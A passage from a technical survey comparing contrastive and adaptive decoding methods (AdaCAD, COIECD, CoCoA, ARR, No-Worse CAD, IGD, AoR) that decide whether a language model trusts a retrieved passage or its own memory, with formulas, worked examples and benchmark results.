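These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had no instruction tuning, and the 2026 comparisons by Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Tao and Agrawal don't include ACD. Kim and colleagues anticipated a problem with instruction-tuned models, which may open with "According to the given context" when they have a passage and go straight to the answer when they don't. The two predictions then differ at the first token because of style, so their entropies give little information about the passage.

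### Does the weight detect noise?

Kim and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well α separates noisy passages from gold ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen noisy case gets a lower α than a randomly chosen gold case, so guessing would score 50%. ACD's α at the first answer token scored 73% on NQ and 80% on both TriviaQA and PopQA. MICD's weight scored 54%, 63% and 69% on the same three datasets, respectively.

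The test paired questions the model could answer closed-book only with noisy passages, and questions it could not answer only with gold passages. A model is usually more certain on questions it can answer closed-book, so $H_{mem}$ alone would separate many of these cases without any information from the passage. The test left out the harder comparison between a noisy and a gold passage for questions the model can answer equally well closed-book.

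MICD sets its weight α from the probability of the top token with and without the passage. If that probability is lower with the passage, α is one minus the probability without the passage. Otherwise, α equals the probability with the passage.

Zhao and colleagues wanted small adjustments when the model is confident in its memory and large ones when it is confident in the text. But their rule can change α abruptly. If the model's top token has probability 0.80 from memory alone, raising the top probability with the passage from 0.79 to 0.80 moves α from 0.20 to 0.80. ACD's weight changes smoothly, which may be one reason it did better on gold passages. Later papers test MICD's weight under the name ConfCD.

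### AdaCAD: measuring disagreement

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, kept CAD's formula and replaced its fixed strength with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two predictions:

$$\alpha = JSD(p_{mem}, p_{ctx}), \qquad q(y) \propto p_{ctx}(y)\left(\frac{p_{ctx}(y)}{p_{mem}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here τ is again 1 + α and ranges from 1, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when they have no overlap. AdaCAD can therefore use a weaker contrast than CAD, but it never gives the text less weight than ordinary decoding does.

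Wang and colleagues tested whether α follows the amount of conflict by comparing two sets of altered passages. In NQ-Swap, a false answer replaces the right one. To build NQ-Synth, they had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions from memory and then wrote each answer into the corresponding passage, so that the passage agreed with the model's memory. In both sets, an answer is scored as correct if it matches the one in the passage.

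| Decoder | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

AdaCAD achieved 40% of CAD's gain when the context conflicted with the model's own knowledge, and suffered only 7% of CAD's loss when the two agreed. The highest contrast strength (α) within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth.

AdaCAD's milder contrast also avoids some of CAD's stranger outputs. Asked how many steps the CN Tower has, CAD produced a sentence about the fastest recorded climb and a man who went up in a wheelchair, while AdaCAD gave the accepted answer of 2,579. Greedy decoding gave 1,776, the count to the main deck.

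Across four base models and six datasets, AdaCAD beat greedy decoding by 2.4 points on average and CAD by 14.2. Most of the gain over greedy decoding comes from NQ-Swap, where following a false passage counts as success. Without that dataset, AdaCAD averages 62.6 on Llama 3 8B, against 62.9 for greedy decoding, and 68.4 against 68.6 on the 70B model, though Llama 2 13B still gains 0.7 points. So on ordinary questions AdaCAD mainly avoided the losses that CAD caused, which greedy decoding avoids too. Nearly all the passages were gold, and noisy ones were not tested separately.

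The method suits summarization better, because a summary's content should depend only on the source document. The first few words of a summary tend to be generic, which keeps the JSD low, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3 for long texts. On TofuEval, a set of meeting transcripts, this raised the factual consistency of Llama 3 70B's summaries from 76.7 to 85.1, compared with 83.9 for CAD.

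### A hesitant passage and a persuasive one

The two weights behave differently in the example of the false passage about France. From memory, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 and Lyon 0.2. With the passage, these become 0.3 and 0.7. The answer changes to Lyon when τ exceeds 0.62.

- **ACD:** the entropies are 0.72 and 0.88 bits, so τ = 0.72/1.60 = 0.45, and the answer stays Paris, with a probability of 0.59.
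- **AdaCAD:** the JSD is 0.19, which comes on top of the text's full weight, so τ = 1.19, and the answer is Lyon, with a probability of 0.78.

Now suppose the passage is more persuasive and raises Lyon's probability to 0.95. The with-context entropy drops to 0.29 bits, so ACD's weight on the passage rises to 0.72. The flip threshold falls to 0.32, and ACD now answers Lyon, with a probability of 0.85. AdaCAD's τ rises to 1.48, and its probability for Lyon rises to 0.99.

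Entropy identifies text that makes the model uncertain, but not misleading text that makes it confident. With only two candidate tokens, when memory and text disagree, ACD always picks the token from the more confident prediction. Its mixture favours the prediction with the larger ratio of log-odds to entropy, and a more confident prediction has higher log-odds and lower entropy. In this example, memory gives Paris a probability of 0.80, so ACD switches to Lyon once Lyon's probability given the text exceeds 0.80. This is a sensible defence against irrelevant pages, but an attacker who writes a blunt false sentence is trying to produce the low entropy that makes ACD favour the text.

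Kim and colleagues' own test on NQ-Swap supports the same conclusion, since ACD gave the false replacement about as often as ordinary decoding did. They present this as a strength because it shows that ACD doesn't mistake a relevant but conflicting passage for noise. It also means ACD offered little protection against a false answer stated plainly in a relevant passage.

A passage that leaves the model uncertain can also be correct. The Australian example has the same numbers but a correct passage, so ACD again computes a weight of 0.45 and keeps Sydney, while ordinary decoding would have answered Canberra. Cases like this could account for ACD's losses on gold passages.

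AdaCAD raises the probability of both Lyon and Canberra from 0.70 to 0.78, because the JSD is 0.19 in each case and cannot show which source is right.

JSD is an imperfect measure of conflict. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and a good passage raises this to 0.99. The JSD is 0.24, higher than for the contradiction between Paris and Lyon, even though the passage and the model's memory favour the same token. This probably explains why AdaCAD's α still reached 0.28 on NQ-Synth. A low JSD doesn't mean the model is confident either because, as Tao and Agrawal point out, two predictions can be similar and both uncertain.

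They also give a real example of a distracting date. The question was when the United States normalized relations with China, and their model had learned the correct answer, 1 January 1979. The passage mentioned "a major announcement in 1978", and with it in the context, ordinary decoding, CAD and AdaCAD all produced 1978.

### COIECD: two strengths for different tokens

AdaCAD and ACD compute one strength per step and apply it to the whole vocabulary. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, which instead sorts the candidate tokens into two groups at each step. The method is based on the hypothesis that natural text stays within a narrow band of entropy. A token that falls outside this band, because it is too surprising or too predictable, may therefore indicate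 a conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

The surprise of a token is $-\log p_{ctx}(y)$. Yuan and colleagues subtract the entropy of the memory prediction and normalize over the vocabulary:

$$p_\delta(y) = \text{softmax}\left(-\log p_{ctx}(y) - H_{mem}\right)$$

Tokens whose $p_\delta$ lies between two bounds count as non-conflicting and get τ = α, while all other tokens get τ = 1 + α. With the paper's setting of α = 1, non-conflicting tokens get their ordinary with-context score and the others get their CAD score.

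The formula has an odd consequence. $H_{mem}$ is the same number for every token, and softmax ignores any constant added to all its inputs, so the memory entropy cancels out. What remains is proportional to $1/p_{ctx}(y)$. With the published bounds, the test then comes down to counting how many tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's with-context probability. If there are two or more, those tokens get the CAD score. If the top token stands alone, it keeps its ordinary score. (The other bound also assigns the CAD score to the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, which have next to no chance of winning.)

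As printed, COIECD applies CAD when the passage leaves the model undecided, and something close to ordinary decoding otherwise. But ACD shifts towards the model's memory when the passage leaves it unsure. In the hesitant version of the Lyon example, Paris has a probability of 0.3, more than a quarter of Lyon's 0.7, so COIECD applies CAD and makes Lyon nearly certain. In the persuasive version, Lyon is already far ahead and is chosen again.

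Yuan and colleagues divided questions by whether the passage conflicted with the model's parametric knowledge. The figures below are exact-match scores for Llama 2 13B on NQ.

| Decoder | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 38.5 | 73.1 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| COIECD | 39.9 | 72.4 |

When every passage contained the answer, COIECD kept most of CAD's small gain and avoided most of its loss. In a separate test on questions the model could not answer alone, Yuan and colleagues used whatever passage a search system ranked first. Greedy decoding scored 16.80, COIECD 16.84 and CAD 16.23. When they filtered out the noisy passages, COIECD's lead over greedy decoding grew to 0.9 points. They conclude that noise is a separate problem, better handled by retrievers and re-rankers.

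### CoCoA: three signals and two versions

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that JSD misses subtle conflicts and cannot separate a useful signal from noise. They combine three measurements:

- The Rényi divergence between the two predictions, which at their setting is $D = -2\log\sum_y\sqrt{p_{mem}(y)\,p_{ctx}(y)}$. It gives more weight to differences among unlikely tokens.
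- The entropy gap, $\Delta H = H_{mem} - H_{ctx}$, which is positive when the passage makes the model more certain.
- The peakedness $m$, the gap between the two highest probabilities in the with-context prediction.

The first two form a conflict score $s$, and all three set the weight λ, which plays the role of τ. Leaving out a tiny constant, the formulas are

$$s = \sigma(D + \Delta H), \qquad \lambda = \sigma\left(5\log m + \log\frac{1-s}{s}\right), \qquad q(y) \propto p_{mem}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{ctx}(y)^{\lambda}$$

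where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At this setting the Rényi divergence is symmetric, like JSD, so it can't be used to tell which source is right either. The entropy gap is directional, but it only shows which prediction is more certain, and persuasive false context can also make a prediction more certain.

The sign in the printed formula also contradicts the explanation given for it. Khandelwal and colleagues explain that high conflict and a peaked prediction should push λ towards 1, but $\log\frac{1-s}{s}$ equals $-(D + \Delta H)$, so more conflict reduces the weight on the text. For the persuasive Lyon passage, the printed formula gives λ = 0.15 and the answer Paris. Reversing the sign to match the explanation gives λ = 0.66 and the answer Lyon.

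According to Jiang and colleagues, the public code instead fixes λ at 0.5 by default and adds a full CAD-style contrast, which makes τ a constant 1.5. This extrapolates beyond the model's prediction with the text at every token, and it also produces the answer "Lyon".

CoCoA's reported scores are the highest of the four methods. With Llama 3 70B, it scored 88.3 on NQ-Swap, compared with 70.1 for AdaCAD and 55.7 for greedy decoding. On NQ, it scored 51.8, compared with 45.4 for AdaCAD and 44.1 for greedy decoding. On the agreeing passages of NQ-Synth, it scored only 1.6 points below greedy decoding. All the passages were gold, so these results don't show how CoCoA performs with noisy retrieval.

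It is unclear which formula produced these scores. The replacement answers in NQ-Swap appear only in the passage, so mixing in the model's predictions from memory should make it less likely to give them. Yet when Khandelwal and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5, Llama 3 8B scored 62.5 on NQ-Swap, well above the 47.8 of greedy decoding. The extra contrast in the code would explain the higher score. However, the adaptive version scored 79.2, so they may not have used the default of a fixed λ for their main results.

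Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA scored below greedy decoding on average with all four of their base models. The average fell from 35.4 to 23.5 with Llama 3 8B and from 45.0 to 20.9 with Qwen2.5 7B. On their conflict benchmark, CoCoA's scores with Llama 3 8B were within two points of CAD's at α = 0.5, which is what a constant τ of 1.5 would produce.

### Retests in 2026

Lee and colleagues ran AdaCAD and COIECD on the same six instruction-tuned models as CAD. The changes below are in points, relative to ordinary sampling. The last column shows the share of correct answers on ordinary passages that each method made wrong.

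| Decoder | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 | 12.2% |
| COIECD | +7.7 | −1.9 | 11.9% |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 3.9% |

COIECD performed almost the same as CAD, so its sorting of tokens made little difference on these models. AdaCAD again did little harm but lost much of the gain. As with NQ-Swap, the first column measures faithfulness to the passage, not accuracy.

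Jiang and colleagues tested the adaptive methods on resistance, the model's ability to keep its correct answer despite a wrong passage. They report exact-match scores for base models.

| Decoder | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.5 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| AdaCAD | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| COIECD | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CoCoA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

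None of the three adaptive methods (AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA) beat greedy decoding on any model. Greedy decoding uses τ = 1, which is usually already past the flip threshold. Recovering the right answer requires a τ below that threshold, but at the settings in this test the three methods never go below 1.

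## Deciding when to trust the text and when to trust memory

A decoder needs τ on one side of the flip threshold to resist a wrong passage and on the other side to use a correct one, so to do both it must choose a side for each question or each token. Four methods from 2026 make this choice explicitly. Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) and No-Worse CAD base it only on the two predictions. Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD) also uses what the user asked for, and Accept-or-Repair (AoR) checks whether the answer appears in the passage.

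### ARR: a direction and a distance

Jiang and colleagues built ARR on the scale they had used to compare the older methods. At each token, it sets

$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 + JSD(p_{mem}, p_{ctx}) & \text{if } \max p_{ctx} > \max p_{mem} \\ 1 - JSD(p_{mem}, p_{ctx}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the highest token probability is greater with the passage than without it, ARR extrapolates as AdaCAD does. Otherwise, it moves the same distance back towards memory. τ can therefore fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

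In the Lyon example, the top probability is 0.80 from memory and 0.70 with the passage, so ARR moves towards memory. The JSD of 0.19 gives τ = 0.81. This shift is in the right direction, but the answer changes to Paris only when τ is below 0.62, so ARR still answers Lyon, with a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.70. The model has to be much more confident from memory than with the passage before ARR changes the answer. If the model gave Paris 0.95 from memory and Lyon only 0.60 with the passage, the threshold would rise to 0.88, τ would fall to 0.72, and ARR would answer Paris.

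The short step helps when the passage is right. With the same numbers for Sydney and Canberra, ARR still answers Canberra, whereas ACD goes back to Sydney. Both methods fail when the passage plainly states something false. When the passage raises Lyon's probability to 0.95, ARR's gate selects the text and τ becomes 1.48, making the false answer even more certain than under ACD.

Jiang and colleagues compared four possible gates by how accurately they distinguished correction from resistance. Checking whether the two top tokens differ did barely better than chance, because they usually differ in both cases. A JSD above 0.5 did somewhat better. Comparing the two entropies or the two top probabilities did best, because both comparisons indicate which prediction is more confident. ACD already uses the entropy comparison, and unlike ARR it can give memory most of the weight even when the JSD is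 small. Jiang and colleagues didn't include ACD as a baseline, though it would have been the most informative one, so we don't know whether ARR improves on it.

### A benchmark fitted to each model

TriState-Bench starts from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, drawn from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. For each fact, a language model rewrites evidence from a web search as a short passage. A false version of the passage replaces the answer with another name of the same type, for example naming John Adams as the first president of the United States.

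Jiang and colleagues sort the facts by what a model knows. The model answers each of a fact's three phrasings once with greedy decoding and several times with random sampling. A phrasing counts as known only if the greedy answer and enough of the sampled answers are right, which filters out lucky guesses. Depending on the model, between 11% and 20% of the facts are classed as wrongly remembered, and these supply the correction questions. The well-remembered facts supply both the agreement questions, which come with the true passage, and the resistance questions, which come with the false one, so a difference between those two scores cannot come from harder questions. Each set has 400 questions, but the selection differs by model, so two models' scores are not based on the same questions.

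The table gives exact-match scores for the four base models. "No text" means greedy decoding without a passage.

| Model | Resistance, no text | Resistance, greedy | Resistance, ARR | Correction, greedy | Correction, ARR | Agreement, greedy | Agreement, ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.5 | 4.5 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 75.0 | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
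| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 1.0 | 15.8 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 88.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.3 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

The no-text scores are below 100, probably because the selection accepted any reply containing the answer, while the test requires an exact match. These scores show how much accuracy there was to preserve. ARR recovers between a sixth and a third of what greedy decoding loses to the false passage, but it lowers correction by 2 to 4 points in three of the models.

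Llama 3 8B improves in all three columns, but part of the improvement has little to do with choosing between memory and text. In the agreement column, where both support the same answer, ARR still gains 12 points and a fixed τ of 0.75 gains 17. Mixing in the closed-book prediction probably makes this model less likely to keep generating text after the answer.

The gate does improve on a fixed mixture. ARR beat a constant τ of 0.75 on both correction and resistance in all four models. The distance matters too. When Jiang and colleagues kept the gate but moved a constant 0.5 in either direction, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 59.9 over the three sets, barely above the 58.8 of greedy decoding. It averaged 63.3 when the JSD set the distance. They attribute the gain to the direction, an explanation that holds against the older contrastive methods but much less so against greedy decoding.

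On four ordinary question sets with trustworthy passages, ARR averaged 1.9 points above greedy decoding with Llama 3 8B and about 1 point below it with the other three models. Some losses on individual sets were much larger. With Qwen2.5 7B, ARR scored 48.4 on NQ, compared with 60.4 for greedy decoding, though it gained almost 6 points on TriviaQA.

Instruction-tuned models benefit less. Resistance rose from 0.8 to 24.5 with Llama 3 8B and from 2.5 to 26.5 with Mistral 7B, while correction fell by 5.8 and 4.5 points respectively. With Llama 2 13B, resistance rose by 10.5 points but correction fell by 17.8, leaving the overall score 6 points lower. These models already use correct passages well, so shifting them towards memory can improve little besides resistance.

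### No-Worse CAD: going back to the closed-book prediction

ARR always mixes the two predictions, so even a passage that adds nothing can change an answer. Tao and Agrawal wanted a decoder that could return to the closed-book prediction exactly. Let $m$ again be the gap, or margin, between a prediction's two highest probabilities. At each token, No-Worse CAD chooses one set of logits:

$$z = \begin{cases} z_{mem} & \text{if } JSD \le 0.3 \text{ and } m_{mem} \ge 0.3 \\ z_{ctx} & \text{otherwise, if } m_{ctx} \ge 0.05 \\ z_{contrast} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

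The contrastive logits come from CoCoA by default, but CAD or AdaCAD can be used instead. If the gate chooses memory at every step, greedy decoding reproduces the closed-book answer word for word. This is the only guarantee behind the method's name, and it covers only the steps at which the gate chooses memory, which a bad passage can prevent.

The hesitant Lyon passage has a JSD of 0.19 and memory's margin is 0.6, so No-Worse CAD answers Paris. With the persuasive passage, the JSD rises to 0.48 and the method answers Lyon. In the Australian version of the hesitant case, it keeps Sydney even though the passage was right. A low JSD means only that the passage changed the prediction moderately, and with two possible answers, the JSD can stay under 0.3 even when the passage changes the model's answer.

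Tao and Agrawal wrote three kinds of passages for NQ questions: restatements of the right answer, distractors, and helpful passages for questions the model had got wrong. The distractors can support a wrong answer. For a question about when the Articles of Confederation took effect (1781), one distractor states that ratification took until 1780 and put the new government into operation. Under ordinary decoding, such passages also led GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 to miss questions they had answered correctly without them.

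With the memory gate alone, raising the JSD limit from 0.1 to 0.5 increased accuracy on distractors from 78.6% to 94.4% but cut accuracy on helpful passages from 90.2% to 45.5%. Tao and Agrawal chose 0.3, which gave 87.6% on distractors and 83.3% on helpful passages. These figures overstate the method's accuracy. The distractor test kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with a margin of at least 0.8 in its first tokens, so memory nearly always met the gate's condition. Tao and Agrawal also tuned the limits on these questions, with no separate test set.

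The unfiltered sets are a fairer test. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, scored by exact match and by GPT-4o mini, which also accepts correct answers that are worded differently.

| Test | Exact match, ordinary | Exact match, No-Worse CAD | Judge, ordinary | Judge, No-Worse CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 36.2 | 66.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| HotpotQA with distractors | 39.2 | 53.8 | 72.1 | 75.8 |
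| NQ | 35.2 | 48.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| PopQA | 62.4 | 72.8 | 83.8 | 84.1 |

No-Worse CAD gains 10 to 30 points on exact match but 0.3 to 3.7 according to the judge. The two measures used somewhat different samples, but the main reason for the gap is most likely that No-Worse CAD changes how answers are worded more than which answers the model gives. The 66.0 is also doubtful, because in an ablation on 100 distractor questions the same model and method scored 31, compared with 29 for ordinary decoding and 50 with no passage.

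No-Worse CAD also does not help the model resist a passage that directly contradicts the correct answer. On the altered passages of NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B gave the false replacement 54.6% of the time with No-Worse CAD, up from 50.6% with ordinary decoding.

On distractors, the decoder took 74% of its tokens from the closed-book prediction, 24% from the with-context prediction and 2% from the contrast. Removing the contrast changed no score by more than a point. These results suggest that nearly all of the method's effect comes from choosing between the closed-book and with-context predictions.

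Lee and colleagues retested No-Worse CAD alongside CAD on their six instruction-tuned models. No-Worse CAD barely changed the average, raising it by 0.3 points on altered passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones. It made only 0.9% of correct answers on ordinary passages wrong, compared with 12.2% for CAD.

### IGD: making the user's purpose part of the formula

The tests of ARR and No-Worse CAD both used prompts instructing the model to answer using only the supplied references. A model that answers "George Washington" despite a passage about John Adams is factually right but has ignored its instructions. The benchmark counts this as a success, but a tenant asking about her lease would need an answer based on the lease itself.

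*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the decoder this missing information. In IGD's strict mode, the prompt tells the model to answer from the context. In its truth mode, the prompt warns that the context may mislead and asks for the factually correct answer. The mode also sets a number in the decoder's formula.

IGD uses three predictions. The first, $p_{ctx}$, comes from the ordinary prompt with all the retrieved text. The second, $p_{snip}$, comes from instructing the model to follow a single snippet, which keyword matching selects from the text as most relevant to the question. The third, $p_{mem}$, is the closed-book prediction, averaged over three differently worded prompts because the wording can change the answer.

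Before decoding, IGD drafts a short answer from the snippet and another from memory. It returns the memory answer outright if the two differ and these conditions hold:

- The three closed-book prompts largely agree on the answer.
- The closed-book prediction makes the memory answer at least three times as likely as the snippet's answer, after adjusting for length.
- The ordinary prompt, with all the text in it, does not make the snippet's answer the more likely one.

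This method, the whole-answer memory filter, judges complete answers, whereas token-by-token methods can start one name and finish another. The last condition limits when the filter applies. In the Lyon example, it doesn't apply because Lyon is the more likely answer under the ordinary prompt.

All other questions go to a correction at each token:

$$q(y) \propto p_{ctx}(y)\left(\frac{p_{snip}(y)}{p_{mem}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

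This resembles CAD, except that λ can be negative. If the snippet and the full text gave the same prediction, τ would be 1 + λ, so a positive λ pushes past the text and a negative one pulls back towards memory. IGD computes λ as a product:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{max}\; a\,(2\pi - 1)\,r$$

The activation $a$ is zero when the JSD between $p_{snip}$ and $p_{mem}$ is below 0.10, and climbs to 1 at a JSD of 0.35. The reliability $r$ shrinks the correction if the favoured source looks weak, for example because the snippet barely supports its own draft answer or the three memory answers disagree. The direction comes from π, a preference for the text between 0 and 1:

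$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{c_{snip}}{c_{mem}}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 16}$$

Here $c$ is a confidence score computed from the entropy $H$ of the 16 most likely tokens. The user's purpose determines $d$, which is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode.

With these settings, the purpose affects the correction far more than confidence does. In truth mode, the correction favours the text only if $c_{snip}$ is more than 7/3 times $c_{mem}$. Since no confidence score exceeds 1, this requires a $c_{mem}$ below 0.43, which means a closed-book entropy above about 2.3 bits. Blunt wording in a passage therefore can't make the correction favour the text if the model has a fairly definite answer of its own. In the persuasive version of the Lyon example, where ARR and ACD both favour the passage, the closed-book entropy is 0.72 bits. With the passage itself as the snippet,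 π is 0.33 in truth mode, so the correction favours Paris, and 0.91 in strict mode, so it favours Lyon.

A correction towards Paris may still be too small to change the answer. With full reliability, $\lambda_{max}$ would have to be about 2 for the answer to change. The hesitant passage has a JSD of only 0.19 and activates just 13% of the correction, so IGD still answers Lyon there unless $\lambda_{max}$ is nearly 7.

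### IGD against ordinary retrieval

Jin and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on three question sets with misleading passages (ConflictBank, NQ-Swap and CounterFact) and three with correct passages among distractors (a version of NQ, TriviaQA and SQuAD). Their baseline, direct RAG, used the same prompt as IGD, including the warning in truth mode, so differences in accuracy come from decoding. The table gives average accuracy in truth mode.

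| Model | Misleading, no text | Misleading, direct RAG | Misleading, IGD | Correct, direct RAG | Correct, IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 70.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.8 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 83.7 | 79.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.1 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 81.3 | 77.3 |

IGD recovers between 62% and 91% of the accuracy lost to misleading passages, far more than the sixth to a third that ARR recovers. However, the two tests used different questions, models and scoring, and ARR also had to counteract a prompt that told the model to follow the references, so the gap is weak evidence about which formula is better. The largest single gain was 65.4 points, for Qwen3 32B on CounterFact.

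When the retrieved passage was correct, accuracy fell for every model on every set, by 0.6 to 7.2 points. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the retrieved text misleads. Based on the averages above, IGD improves Qwen3 32B's overall accuracy once more than about 5% of questions have misleading passages, and Llama 3 8B's once more than about 15% do. These break-even points assume that the model remembers the true answer as often as it does here. It would remember the answer less often on questions about recent events or obscure facts, so a pull towards memory would correct fewer errors and cause more.

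Across all five models, direct RAG gave the passage's false answer 57.9% of the time, compared with 22.5% for IGD. Correct answers rose from 25.8% with direct RAG to 58.3% with IGD. Refusals and answers that matched neither the false answer nor the correct one also grew slightly as a share of the total, so steering a model away from a false answer does not always lead it to the correct one.

In strict mode, Jin and colleagues scored the model on whether it followed the same misleading passages. IGD matched or beat direct RAG on every misleading set, and its largest gain was 18 points, for Qwen2.5 14B on NQ-Swap. One decoder can therefore handle both questions that should be answered from the text and questions that should be answered from memory, if it is told which source to trust. The experiments supplied the mode along with the prompt, but a deployed system would have to infer it from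 questions that rarely state it.

Removing parts of IGD shows which ones matter. These are changes in average accuracy for Qwen2.5 14B in truth mode.

| Change to IGD | Misleading passages | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No token correction | −20.9 | +1.3 |
| One memory prompt instead of three | −19.2 | +4.1 |
| No whole-answer filter | −10.7 | −0.1 |
| No setting for the user's purpose | −10.6 | +1.3 |
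| No reliability scaling | −5.1 | −5.3 |
| No JSD activation | −3.2 | −3.9 |

The whole-answer filter seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it adds almost 11 points on misleading passages with no measurable loss on correct ones. The token correction and the extra memory prompts produce larger gains but lose some accuracy on correct text. Reliability scaling and JSD activation help with both misleading and correct text, because they limit the correction when there is little basis for it.

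Replacing IGD's keyword matcher with GPT-5 slightly lowered its accuracy, even though the share of snippets that supported the answer rose from 83% to 99% on correct passages and from 79% to 87% on misleading ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that keyword matching picks shorter spans packed with answer words, which suit the decoder's formulas better. On misleading sets, the passage's answer is false, so a snippet that supports it better also strengthens the case for a false answer.

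### Methods that intervene only for the text

Some systems need only strict mode, so the only decision is when to increase the passage's influence. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, train a small classifier to predict whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory. The classifier uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. If it predicts no conflict, the system uses greedy decoding. Otherwise it uses CAD with a strength that depends on the same weights. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the score from 47.2 to 65.3 on NQ-Swap and from 67.4 to 73.4 on NQ, but lowered it by 0.6 on TriviaQA. The NQ-Swap gain again consists of false answers copied from the passage, and the method has no way to switch back to memory when the passage is wrong.

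AoR, by Lee and colleagues, makes the decision after the model has produced a whole answer:

1. Sample an ordinary answer. If it occurs in the passage, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, sample a closed-book answer for use in the memory veto.
3. Generate a replacement with CAD. If that fails the checks, try instructive decoding, which contrasts the ordinary prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage.
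4. Return the first replacement that occurs in the passage and passes the veto. If neither does, return the first one that at least passes the veto, or failing that the original answer.

The check is a string match that ignores punctuation, capitalisation and articles and requires the answer's words to appear in the passage as one unbroken sequence. The memory veto then blocks any replacement that repeats the closed-book answer when the passage favours another answer. For multiple-choice questions, the veto compares how much of each option's wording occurs in the passage. If any option matches better than the model's closed-book choice, the veto stops the model from generating the closed-book choice's letter.

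A false answer passes this check if the passage states it. AoR accepts Lyon at once, and it would try to replace a correct answer of Paris if the passage mentioned only Lyon. This happened with a question about who voices Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2*. The model correctly answered Jay Baruchel, but the altered passage named Neal Dahlen. CAD still produced Jay Baruchel, so AoR rejected the answer and used instructive decoding, which produced Neal Dahlen. The benchmark scores that as correct. AoR is designed for faithfulness to the passage and does not protect against misleading text. Lee and colleagues warn that support from a passage does not establish that an answer is true.

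AoR works well for its intended purpose. Averaged over six models, it scored 12.5 points higher than ordinary sampling on counterfactual passages and 2.3 points higher on ordinary passages. No other decoder in the comparison clearly improved on both.

### Where contrastive decoders gain and lose

The same check explains why the others fall short. Let $S$ be the event that the initial answer occurs in the passage, and let $\Delta$ be a decoder's average change in score. Then

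$$\text{total change} = P(S)\,\Delta_S + P(\text{not } S)\,\Delta_{\text{not } S}$$

Lee and colleagues measured both terms for each decoder. The columns below add up to its total change in points, apart from rounding.

| Decoder | Counterfactual, answer in passage | Counterfactual, answer not in passage | Ordinary, answer in passage | Ordinary, answer not in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | −0.2 | +8.0 | −3.4 | +1.3 |
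| COIECD | −0.2 | +7.9 | −3.3 | +1.4 |
| AdaCAD | +0.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| No-Worse CAD | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| CAD against another question's passage | −0.7 | +6.5 | −2.1 | +1.8 |
| Instructive decoding | 0.0 | +5.8 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| AoR | 0.0 | +12.5 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

Every decoder helped when the first answer was missing from the passage, but every contrastive decoder lost points on ordinary passages by changing first answers that were already there. These made up 84% of first answers on ordinary passages, so small losses on them outweighed larger gains on the rest. CAD changed 18.5% of them, and in 41% of those changes the new answer did not appear in the passage.

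Lee and colleagues applied CAD only to answers that failed the check, which raised its score on ordinary passages from 72.6 to 76.0 and left its score on counterfactual passages at about 68. Every other decoder they applied this way also improved on average. On ordinary passages, AoR replaced four of the 24,639 correct first answers with wrong ones. In those four cases, the answer appeared in the passage only as part of a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian".

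Removing the memory veto lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on FaithEval, a multiple-choice set whose passages support false answers, but left the ordinary average unchanged. In one FaithEval question about what would most likely form a fossil, the model chose "a bone", while the passage supported minerals. AoR blocked the letter for "a bone", and CAD then chose "a mineral".

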